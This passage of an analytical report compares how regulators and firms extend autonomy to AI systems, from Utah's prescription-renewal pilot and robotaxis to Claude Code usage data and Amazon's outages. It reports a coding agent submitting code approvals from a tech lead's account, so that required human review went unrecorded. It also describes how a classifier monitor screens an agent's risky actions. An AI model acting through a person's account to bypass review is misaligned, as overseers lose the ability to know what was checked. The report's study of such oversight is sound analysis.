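On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

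The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. They added that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. Their reply addresses the board's concern about phase one but not its main concern, which was about phase two. The two sides have since formed a working group.

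The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, argued in June that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and that evaluators should also check whether the system misses clinically significant problems or works less well for some groups of patients. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised a problem that error rates would not measure. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care, and patients who renew by chatting with software may skip the visit.

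Several objections changed the pilot. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Office proposed that Doctronic delete a clause denying liability for malpractice and stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200. It also recommended adding screening for patients on blood thinners and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot's drug list. The Office has since removed flecainide and a headache drug from the list.

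In the memorandum, the Office concedes the main medical risk, which is that the pilot treats chronic disease, where long-term records matter most. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their health records instead of requiring it, partly because many American clinicians and pharmacists already renew drugs with limited information. It also argued that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results for blood thinners and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, which suggests that the exclusion was incomplete.

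### What set the dates in Utah

Doctronic approached the state, and commercial interest clearly influenced the pilot's timing. The company reports in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that it raised $65 million in under a year. It charges patients $4 for a renewal, which it says covers identity checks and retrieving records, so none of the fee pays for a physician's time. The founders, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), predict that the cost of an AI consultation will fall from a few dollars to pennies within a few years. If they are right, physician review will soon be almost the whole cost of a renewal, and the company will have a strong reason to end that review.

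Doctronic also argues that faster renewals serve the public interest, pointing out that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription, so by his estimate faster renewals could not prevent most of these deaths. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits in its three-month update because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

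Commercial pressure has not determined how quickly the pilot has advanced since then. About seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in phase one. The Office has welcomed the system's overcaution and said it is in no hurry to reduce it. The 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision by the Office.

A medication group could advance on the record of an earlier version of the system, because the agreement provides for regular updates but does not restart the count after one. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

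### One trial for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR had this autonomy from the start, rather than gaining it after a period under supervision. The company, IDx, had to show in one trial that the finished product met accuracy targets set in advance.

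IDx froze the software before the trial. Staff at ten primary care sites, who had no experience of photographing eyes, used it on 900 people with diabetes but no known eye damage. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same people's eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results. Results were complete for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

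| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of people with the disease whom the software detected | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198) |
| Specificity: the share of people without it whom the software cleared | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) |

The software missed 25 people with the disease, so about 4 per cent of those it cleared should have seen a specialist. The sensitivity estimate is based on 198 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent, below the trial's 85 per cent target. A larger trial would have given a more precise estimate.

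The design avoided two weaknesses of the Utah data. The graders worked from better images than the software had, so they could find disease that it failed to record. They also graded without seeing the software's results, whereas Utah's physicians responded to the system's recommendations. Utah could similarly have independent physicians interview a sample of patients from the beginning, without seeing what the system had asked or recommended.

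One trial was enough partly because the task was narrow. The software checks one kind of image, which changes little, for one disease. Nearly a quarter of the people in the trial had that disease, so the trial tested the software on many hard cases in six months. Most missed cases can still be caught in time, because the damage usually develops slowly and patients should be screened again within a year. A trial of 190 drugs, each with its own risks, would have to be far larger to give the same assurance about each one.

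In this case, the timing of permission depended on evidence. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded IDx in 2010 and waited eight years to be allowed to sell its software. The company also accepted liability for the software's errors, which Doctronic did not do under its original terms.

The FDA has since cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020, and American insurers gained a billing code for this kind of test in 2021. Use grew slowly, and Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims under that code in a large insurance database up to mid-2023. Evidence of benefit also came later, from a trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist. Permission to act alone did not make clinics adopt the software quickly, which supports Narayanan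 and Kapoor's view that organisations are slow to change.

### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. They must have $5 million of insurance, report crashes and explain how the police can deal with a driverless car.

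These rules set an order of stages but, like Doctronic's agreement, no maximum crash rate. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car probably crashes less than once in 17,000 miles, whereas human drivers typically go several hundred thousand miles between police-recorded crashes.

In August 2023 the Commission allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had objected after recording dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, acknowledged that the data needed to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

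Cruise reported in April 2023 that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting. The company was under pressure to grow, since General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the collision and did not detect that she was underneath. A million miles of ordinary driving had given no indication of how the car would behave in this situation, and a human driver would almost certainly have kept the car still.

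The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It concluded that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not making clear in its first account that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise received permission to expand before the evidence could justify it, and its growth plans help to explain why it sought permission so early. Withdrawing the permission worked much better than extending it. One severe failure and Cruise's unreliable account of it were enough for the DMV to act, without proof that the company's average crash rate was too high. Most of the promotion rules proposed for AI agents do not require the organisation to report its failures honestly.

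### Waymo's record and Tesla's monitors

Waymo kept its permits and has published far more evidence than its competitors. Its researchers compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, they found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Over 96 million miles, up to June 2025, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer of these crashes and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

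These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the data because companies must report such crashes to the federal government. The evidence on deaths is thinner, because 96 million miles is about a third of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death.

Most of this evidence did not exist when California granted the final permission. Waymo had driven about 7 million miles without a driver by the end of October 2023, and it could collect the rest only because regulators had let it expand. This supports the argument that each extension produces evidence the previous stage could not. It also means the first passengers and pedestrians bore a risk that nobody could yet measure well.

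A fleet with a good average safety record can still repeat the same fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, including after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled the software in its fleet.

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Texas had no equivalent of California's staged permits at the time. In October, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that he expected to remove these employees from cars in large parts of the city by the end of the year. Some cars began carrying passengers without them in January 2026.

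Tesla told investors in October that its Austin cars had driven more than 250,000 miles. Bishop estimated that comparing crash rates takes about a million. The cars also had a monitor on board for those miles, so the miles are evidence about the car and the monitor together. The same problem affects the much larger safety figures that Tesla publishes for its customers' cars, because those customers must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla also asked the federal regulator to keep its descriptions of individual crashes confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the crashes were or who caused them.

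Commercial pressure seems to have set the target date. Musk announced a deadline rather than a crash rate the cars had to reach, and in November shareholders approved a pay package for him that depends partly on putting a million robotaxis into service. Evidence may have affected how Tesla proceeded, since it missed the deadline by a few weeks and began with only a few cars. Tesla published no condition for the cars to meet, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they met one.

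### What an ordinary firm lacks

The rules worked best where somebody who did not profit from an extension could refuse it. Utah's Office kept Doctronic in phase one, and the DMV took away Cruise's permits against the company's interests. At the invoice firm, the finance manager who authorises a promotion also gains from a smaller payroll. The firm could give this decision, like the decision to raise a ceiling, to someone outside the accounts department, such as its internal auditor. That person would still work for the firm but would have less reason to accept a weak record.

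Regulators also hear about failures from people the company does not control. Pharmacists can challenge Doctronic's renewals, and a school district noticed what Waymo's cars were doing around buses. The invoice firm's suppliers could do the same if they had an easy way to report a wrong payment to someone outside the accounts department. They will report underpayments much more readily than overpayments, so the firm would still need to check a sample of payments.

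Getting reliable answers to compare a system with is expensive. IDx could pay a specialist centre to grade the eyes of 819 people because its whole product depended on the result. Few firms would do the same for one internal process. A blind second review of several hundred invoices is an affordable substitute, but many processes, such as answering customers' complaints, have no agreed right answer.

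Ordinary firms have some advantages over these regulators. Within a day, the invoice firm can retest a new model, cap its losses and go back to requiring approval in advance. It also doesn't have to negotiate its pass mark with the company that sells the system. Utah wrote agreement rates into its later pilots, but a firm can set them before its first trial, when nobody knows the results.

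## What firms have done: usage data, surveys and withdrawals

Utah and California publish the conditions under which an AI system may do more on its own, but ordinary firms seldom publish theirs, if they have any. Outsiders therefore have to infer from firms' actions how they decide. The evidence includes developers' usage data, surveys of managers and the few cases in which a firm has publicly withdrawn autonomy from an AI system.

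### What each view predicts

If firms make AI systems earn their autonomy, it should grow and shrink at different times than if cost and competition decide.

| | If autonomy is earned | If cost and competition decide |
|---|---|---|
| When it grows | After new evidence about the system's work | When deadlines tighten, reviewers become expensive or rivals move first |
| Where it grows | In processes where the system has a good record | Wherever review costs more than the firm's own losses from errors |
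| When it shrinks | After any failure that makes the record look too optimistic | Only after failures that are expensive or public |

Both views predict tighter review after an outage that costs a firm millions, because the outage is also new evidence. A small failure that nobody outside the firm noticed would be more useful for telling the views apart. If the firm tightened review anyway, it was probably responding to the evidence, since it had little else to respond to. If a firm dropped a review the week before a deadline without any new results, cost would be the obvious explanation.

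Supporters of fixed limits mostly recommend what firms should do rather than predict what they will do. But a firm that took their advice would be easy to recognise, because it would still require a person to approve some of its AI systems' actions after years without an error.

### How people supervise Claude Code

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The second is the API that other companies use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. The API data covers far more kinds of work, but Anthropic sees each action in isolation. It sampled 998,481 of these actions. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying records, so Claude classified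 them. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits.

A turn, in the table, is the work the agent does between a user's message and the moment it stops.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
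| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| Length of a typical turn | About 45 seconds, with little change |
| Length of the longest turns (1 in 1,000) | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| API actions with some human involvement | 87% in the simplest tasks, 67% in highly complex ones |
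| API actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", which is close to the idea of earned autonomy.

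Anthropic's data on its own staff's usage seem to support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, people also intervene less when there is less to correct, so interventions could have fallen without anyone trusting Claude more.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because one measures how long the model runs and the other how long a person would need. METR's estimate also assumes a 50 per cent success rate, which few firms would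 accept from a system working alone. Users who stop the agent well short of five-hour tasks may want a higher success rate.

### Trust, habit or a default setting

Habit could produce the same rise in automatic approval, since users who are tired of approving actions may switch the prompts off without having formed any opinion of the agent's work. Anthropic responds that experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they are still watching. But the increase is modest, as the technology news site The Decoder noted. Some of it would happen anyway, because users who have switched the prompts off can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead.

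Many interruptions are not corrections. Across all users, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or give it missing context in about 3 turns out of 100.

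The product's settings could also explain part of the trend. During the study, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so the rate of automatic approval could rise much more than it could fall. Even users who wanted to give Claude more independence from the first day had to find the setting first. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the increase may reflect people setting up the product to suit their preferences.

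Automatic approval may rise with experience partly because of which users stay. Anthropic's figures, published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, including weekends, and such people may have been unusually willing from the start to let an agent run. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve everything automatically and the other 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent even though nobody's trust has grown. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from users changing their behaviour.

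Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A typical instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions, or about 40 per cent more over the whole scale. Most of the raw gap therefore reflects differences in what experts do and which tools they use, but the remainder suggests that people who understand a task delegate more of it.

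This only partly fits the idea of earned autonomy. Success could be verified from the records in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions rated intermediate or above in expertise, compared with 15 per cent of novice sessions. But the difference lay in the person giving the instructions, not in the agent's track record. In the invoice firm, a clerk who knows the suppliers well might safely hand over more work than a new clerk could with the same system.

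In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would use auto mode by default on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, software judges the riskier actions, so users have some protection even if they approve nothing themselves. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of these plans, and promised to email the administrators of large organisations before the change reached them. If an administrator does nothing, the new default will apply and the AI system will have more autonomy.

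As evidence for the change, Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests. But the change applies to every customer on those plans at once, regardless of their experience with the agent. Supporters of earned autonomy, such as Harris, want evidence from each organisation's own work. After a change like this, a rise in automatic approval is very weak evidence that users' trust has grown.

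### Complex and irreversible actions

If autonomy is earned, people should supervise an agent more closely when the work is difficult, unless it already has a good record at that work. In Anthropic's API data, people are less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, and that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. On the second explanation, firms using the agent would be reducing review because it takes too long, rather than because of the agent's record.

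The finding is less worrying than it sounds because complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous. A one-line change to a payment system can do more immediate harm than a compiler that an agent writes in a test folder, which can do none until somebody uses it. Anthropic also had Claude score the risk and autonomy of groups of similar actions from 1 to 10. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real work.

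This pattern fits all three views, because a firm that follows evidence, counts costs or sets limits according to harm would let software check a server's health before letting it handle medical records.

The low share of irreversible actions can understate the risk. If an agent looks up 124 records and then sends one payment, only 0.8 per cent of its actions are irreversible, but the payment is the one that matters. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8 per cent is about 8,000. The sample also over-represents agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents editing files, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of it. A firm assessing its own agent should ask whether the agent can do anything irreversible and how much harm that could cause, rather than what share of its actions are irreversible.

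The agent's own behaviour also affects how much autonomy it has. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. It asked most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which is another way for a vendor to influence how closely its customers supervise. Anthropic does not know whether Claude asks at the right moments.

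### Longer runs and new models

Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the sudden jumps at each better model that would be expected if capability alone determined autonomy. It concluded that other causes must contribute, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

That is a reasonable inference, but a measure based on one turn in a thousand is fragile. From mid-January 2026 the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that new users, whose number doubled between January and mid-February, changed the mix, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. A change in who uses the product might also have contributed to the earlier increase in length.

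Newer telemetry shows a less smooth trend. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* separated Claude Code's turns by model and found that the longest turns with Opus 4.6 stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes. Those with its successor, Opus 4.7, started shorter in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes as people began to adopt it, and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish Research suggests that users explore what each new model can do and gain trust in it until the length of long turns stabilises.

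Users started cautiously with the new model, as a promotion rule would require. But the rise to 150 minutes and the later fall look more like experimentation than a judgement based on results, since users tried much longer runs within weeks and then returned to roughly where they had been with the old model.

The length of a run is also a poor measure of how much an agent does alone. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that checked something every ten minutes. It also reports that in 83 per cent of the longest turns, people were active for at most 30 per cent of the time, while the same was true of only 9 per cent of ordinary turns. This difference follows almost by definition, because a turn ends when a person steps in.

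Long turns with little supervision produced about 11 times as many net lines of code as long turns with a lot of supervision. Jellyfish Research cautions that the gap may come from the type of task rather than the level of supervision, and that low supervision may also go with agents drifting away from their goal. Line counts also don't separate useful code from code that somebody will later have to remove.

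### Agents in production

Programmers can test much of what a coding agent produces. Agents that prepare insurance requests or answer employees' questions are harder to check, and firms seem to restrict them more. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use.

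Of these systems, 68 per cent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than 5. People checked the output in 74 per cent of them. Among the 20 teams interviewed, 16 set out the sequence of tasks in advance, so the agent could decide how to do each task but not which to do next. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

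The teams limited the harm that errors could do. One agent that investigates faults in computer systems wrote reports for engineers but could not change anything. Several teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes inside the company matter less and an expert is usually nearby. Others used a second model to score the agent's answers, sent the low-scoring ones to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. This sampling is similar to the invoice firm's later review.

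These teams treat reliability as their main problem, and they constrain agents because they don't yet trust them to be right. Research prototypes took many more steps without human intervention than deployed systems did, which suggests that teams become more careful when real users depend on the result.

But most teams did not have the evidence needed to apply a promotion rule. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal set of test cases with known answers. In the survey, only 39 per cent had compared their agent with people or existing software. One team's insurance agent made errors that might be noticed only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Such a team can restrict its agent according to the harm the agent might do, as supporters of fixed limits recommend, but will struggle to show that the agent's performance justifies more autonomy.

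Cost also matters to these teams, but it creates less pressure than in the race models. Productivity was a reason for building the agent in 80 per cent of cases. Teams reported that agents were about ten times faster than people even when they took minutes or longer to respond, as 66 per cent of the systems could. A firm that has already made a process ten times faster gains relatively little from removing the last human check, unless that check has become the main delay.

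The figures are rough. The 68 per cent comes from 60 answers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the sample was not random. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025. The study did not follow the same systems over time, so it shows how firms restricted autonomy but not what later persuaded them to extend it.

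### What managers tell surveys

In July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Only 6 per cent of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core processes alone (Lichtenberg, 2025). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell automation, sponsored the research. Full trust is also a demanding standard, and some firms that lack it let agents do a good deal of less important work.

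In three surveys, the technology publication VentureBeat has asked more specifically whether firms let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review, or are building towards this. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) covers the earliest survey, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers the latest.

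| | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building towards them | About two thirds | 75% | 56% |
| Had a system pass its tests and then fail customers | About half | 49% | 61% |

The August figure for failures covers only firms that test before deployment. The July and August figures for unreviewed changes cover only firms that use autonomous agents. Among these firms, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 per cent in July to 42 per cent in August. In August, 32 per cent already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and a further 24 per cent were working towards allowing them.

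Most of the firms that tested their systems had still seen one fail customers, and more firms decided to keep a person involved. This is what earned autonomy would look like if these firms were learning from failure.

The samples are too weak to support that conclusion, however. Each survey drew on a different, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members. Even if the groups had been random, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 6 to 32 percentage points, assuming about 90 of July's firms used autonomous agents. Plumb notes that August's group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the figure also fell among them, from 88 to 61 per cent.

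Another reason for doubt is that the share of Plumb's respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month. Firms rarely adopt new software that quickly, so the August respondents may have come from a different kind of firm. June's figure was also about two thirds, so July's may have been unusually high rather than the start of a decline.

One result in the July survey appears to contradict earned autonomy. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that firms whose tests had already proved unreliable were the most likely to remove people from the process. These firms may be ignoring evidence, but the number of agents they run could also explain the result. A firm that runs a hundred agents will have more failures than one that runs two, and more reason to automate its reviews. To separate the effects, a survey would have to compare firms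 with similar numbers of agents, or question the same firms before and after a failure.

Managers' spending plans also changed little. When VentureBeat asked which kind of investment in reliability would grow most, human review was the most common answer, at 31 per cent in July and 30 per cent in August. If many more firms had decided to keep people reviewing changes, more of them might have planned to pay for it. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of the leaders it surveyed expect most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Deloitte advises companies on such changes, and the leaders' expectations are not evidence that agents will have earned that autonomy by 2030.

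A manager may also be wrong about what the firm does now. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes an audit by Adam Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up. While Bashi AI required a second person to approve each code change before merging it, 71 of the 263 merged changes had no approval except one that a coding agent had submitted from Manji's account. The agent submitted all 86 approvals that his account gave to his engineers' changes, and GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded every one as his.

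Manji did not record which approvals he had decided on himself and only asked the agent to submit, so even he cannot reconstruct how much review took place. He could have answered a survey in good faith by saying that Bashi AI kept human approval. Giving each agent its own account, as Pipeline Mag recommends, would show whether a person had approved a change, though it would not make anyone review more carefully.

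### Klarna's return to human agents

Withdrawals should be the best test of the two views, but the public mostly hears about failures that were expensive or embarrassing. A firm that restores a review after a small mistake has no reason to announce it. The known cases are therefore biased towards the cost view, whether or not that view is right about firms in general.

The best-known reversal is by Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 it introduced an AI assistant that was handling two thirds of its customer service chats within a month. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna announced that across 2.3 million conversations, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent, and people resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

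Finextra reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person, according to Fortune (2025). The early figures came from 2.3 million cases, a very large record by the standards of the rule of three, but they may have been accurate and still incomplete. Average satisfaction can stay level while a minority of customers with difficult problems get much worse service, and a customer who gives up does not make a repeat inquiry.

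Executives rarely admit so openly that cost decided how far they went. Klarna also bears much of the loss from poor service, because dissatisfied customers can switch to another payment company. Under the cost formula, this gave Klarna a financial reason to correct the mistake, which a firm that underpays small suppliers might not have.

It is less clear that Klarna withdrew any autonomy. It guaranteed customers a way to reach a person, but the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries after the announcement, according to CX Dive. Klarna had never relied on software alone. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* notes that it was already outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, whom it hoped to replace with people working remotely on flexible terms. TechInformed adds that the new agents were freelance and that Klarna still intended to shrink its staff.

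The assistant's workload then grew from the equivalent of 700 full-time agents at the start of 2025 to 853 by the third quarter, and Klarna said it had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna also had more customers by then, so the assistant was not necessarily handling a larger share of inquiries. But Klarna would hardly have let the workload grow by a fifth if it had lost confidence in the assistant.

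### Two disputed cases at Amazon

Amazon has tightened its reviews of engineers' work after outages at least once, and reportedly twice. In both cases, it disputes that AI caused the outages.

In December 2025 an interruption affected Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times later reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages, and AWS published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon says there was only one such event and blames human error in setting a role's access permissions. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or without one. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about it.

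Amazon nevertheless introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In effect, this stopped engineers, and any AI tools working through their accounts, from using such access alone. Amazon has given no date for lifting the requirement.

If Amazon's account is right, this is the kind of case that is hardest for the cost view to explain. The failure did little damage, and the day after the newspaper story, Amazon said the safeguards were already in place, so publicity probably did not prompt them. But on the same account, Amazon learned about its access controls, not about the reliability of an AI system. If the Financial Times is right, Amazon took autonomy back from an AI tool after a minor failure, as a promotion rule would require.

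In the second case, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from the checkout, their accounts and product prices for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal meeting that mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that somebody removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from another document before the meeting. It also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

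Business Insider gave the most detailed account of the changes. According to NDTV's summary of it, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most important systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

Amazon rejects much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

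That denial contradicts the reported rule on senior sign-off, but not necessarily the 90-day reset. A requirement for two reviews of every change to a critical system applies to all engineers, whether or not they use AI, but it would still reduce how much AI-written code could reach customers with little human attention. Amazon's description of the wiki incident is also less reassuring than the company seems to have intended, because if an engineer acted on an agent's bad advice without checking it, the outage happened even with a person in the loop.

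Both views can explain the reset. The outages were new evidence about Amazon's safeguards, and the restrictions reportedly applied only to the systems where mistakes did the most damage. But the outages were also costly and visible to every customer who tried to check out. The cost view would be harder to defend if Amazon had imposed the same reset after a week of small faults that shoppers never saw.

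The 90 days would have ended in about June, but it is unclear whether Amazon lifted the requirements then. By then, some of its engineers doubted that human review was the solution. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the company's top security engineer considered human approval unreliable because people are inconsistent.

Pressure to use AI also continued. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published in October, Amazon's senior engineers tell their colleagues that AI will be central to software engineering and that those who don't learn to use it risk being left behind. They concede that measures such as AI tool adoption are "deeply flawed", but say that these still correlate well with the results that matter. The memo also recommends looking at the lowest tenth of AI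 adoption to find teams that have not embraced the tools, according to *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026).

Using AI more does not necessarily reduce supervision, since an engineer could let an agent write every line and still read all of it. But pressure to adopt AI could leave reviewers at Amazon with more code than they can read, as a target for output did at the company that He and colleagues studied. The memo lists code reviews among the things Amazon has counted, but that count would keep rising even if reviewers had stopped reading what they approved.

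## How AI developers extend autonomy inside their own companies

The companies that build AI systems are the hardest test for all three views. They know their systems better than any customer does and use them first, so they are the best placed to grant autonomy based on evidence of how the systems perform. They also face the fiercest competition, which Amodei calls a race to the bottom. OpenAI likewise argues that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

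The possible harm also differs. If the invoice system fails, the firm or its suppliers lose money, whereas an unreleased model that fails may break into another organisation's computers. Developers therefore have more reason than most firms to set fixed limits, and outsiders have more reason to ask whether those limits work.

### Anthropic's software approver

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier decides whether to allow many of the actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. The classifier is a language model, and it checks only the riskier actions. Claude Code can read and search files without approval because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since the user can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier, unless the user has already allowed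 that specific kind of command.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at more length and may allow it. Both stages see the user's messages and the action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use those to persuade the classifier. Shajari's design similarly stops an agent from judging its own record.

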